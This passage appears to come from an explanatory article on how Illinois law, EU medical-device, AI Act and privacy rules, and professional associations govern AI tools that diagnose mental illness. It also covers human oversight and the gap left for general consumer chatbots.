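Illinois has gone much further than the federal government. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, defines therapy to include services provided to diagnose a person's mental health. Only licensed professionals may offer these services to the public, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and some support, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically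 with clients, or produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed. They also may not use it to "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, that last ban could cover software that rates depression from an interview, even if a psychologist checks every rating. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it is unclear how the limits apply to psychiatrists.

#### The European Union

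The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could for a suicidal patient. Unlike American law, the regulation has no exemption for tools whose reasoning a clinician can check.

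Under the AI Act of 2024, AI in devices that need this outside assessment counts as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee and override them and remain aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't specify how to show that overseers aren't simply agreeing with the system. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

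European privacy law restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a machine's diagnosis might still count as an automated decision after a doctor signs it, if the doctor nearly always agrees with the machine. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to psychiatry.

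#### Professional bodies

The main American psychiatric and psychological associations want a human to make the final decision. The American Psychiatric Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to emphasise that these tools should assist clinicians, not replace them. In its 2025 guidance for practitioners, the American Psychological Association makes psychologists responsible for final decisions and tells them not to rely blindly on AI recommendations. It also has an advice page, *Discussing AI use in therapy*, to help clinicians talk to patients who already use chatbots for emotional support. Frances advises psychiatrists to ask about chatbot use at every evaluation and to consider whether a chatbot has contributed to the patient's illness.

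These statements bind or guide clinicians, so they have little effect on someone who asks a general chatbot at home. The FDA's advisers did not fill that gap. The committee's chair opened the November meeting by saying it would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A company that builds a diagnostic product for the public and tests it carefully therefore faces stricter rules than one whose general chatbot gives the same diagnosis when a user asks.
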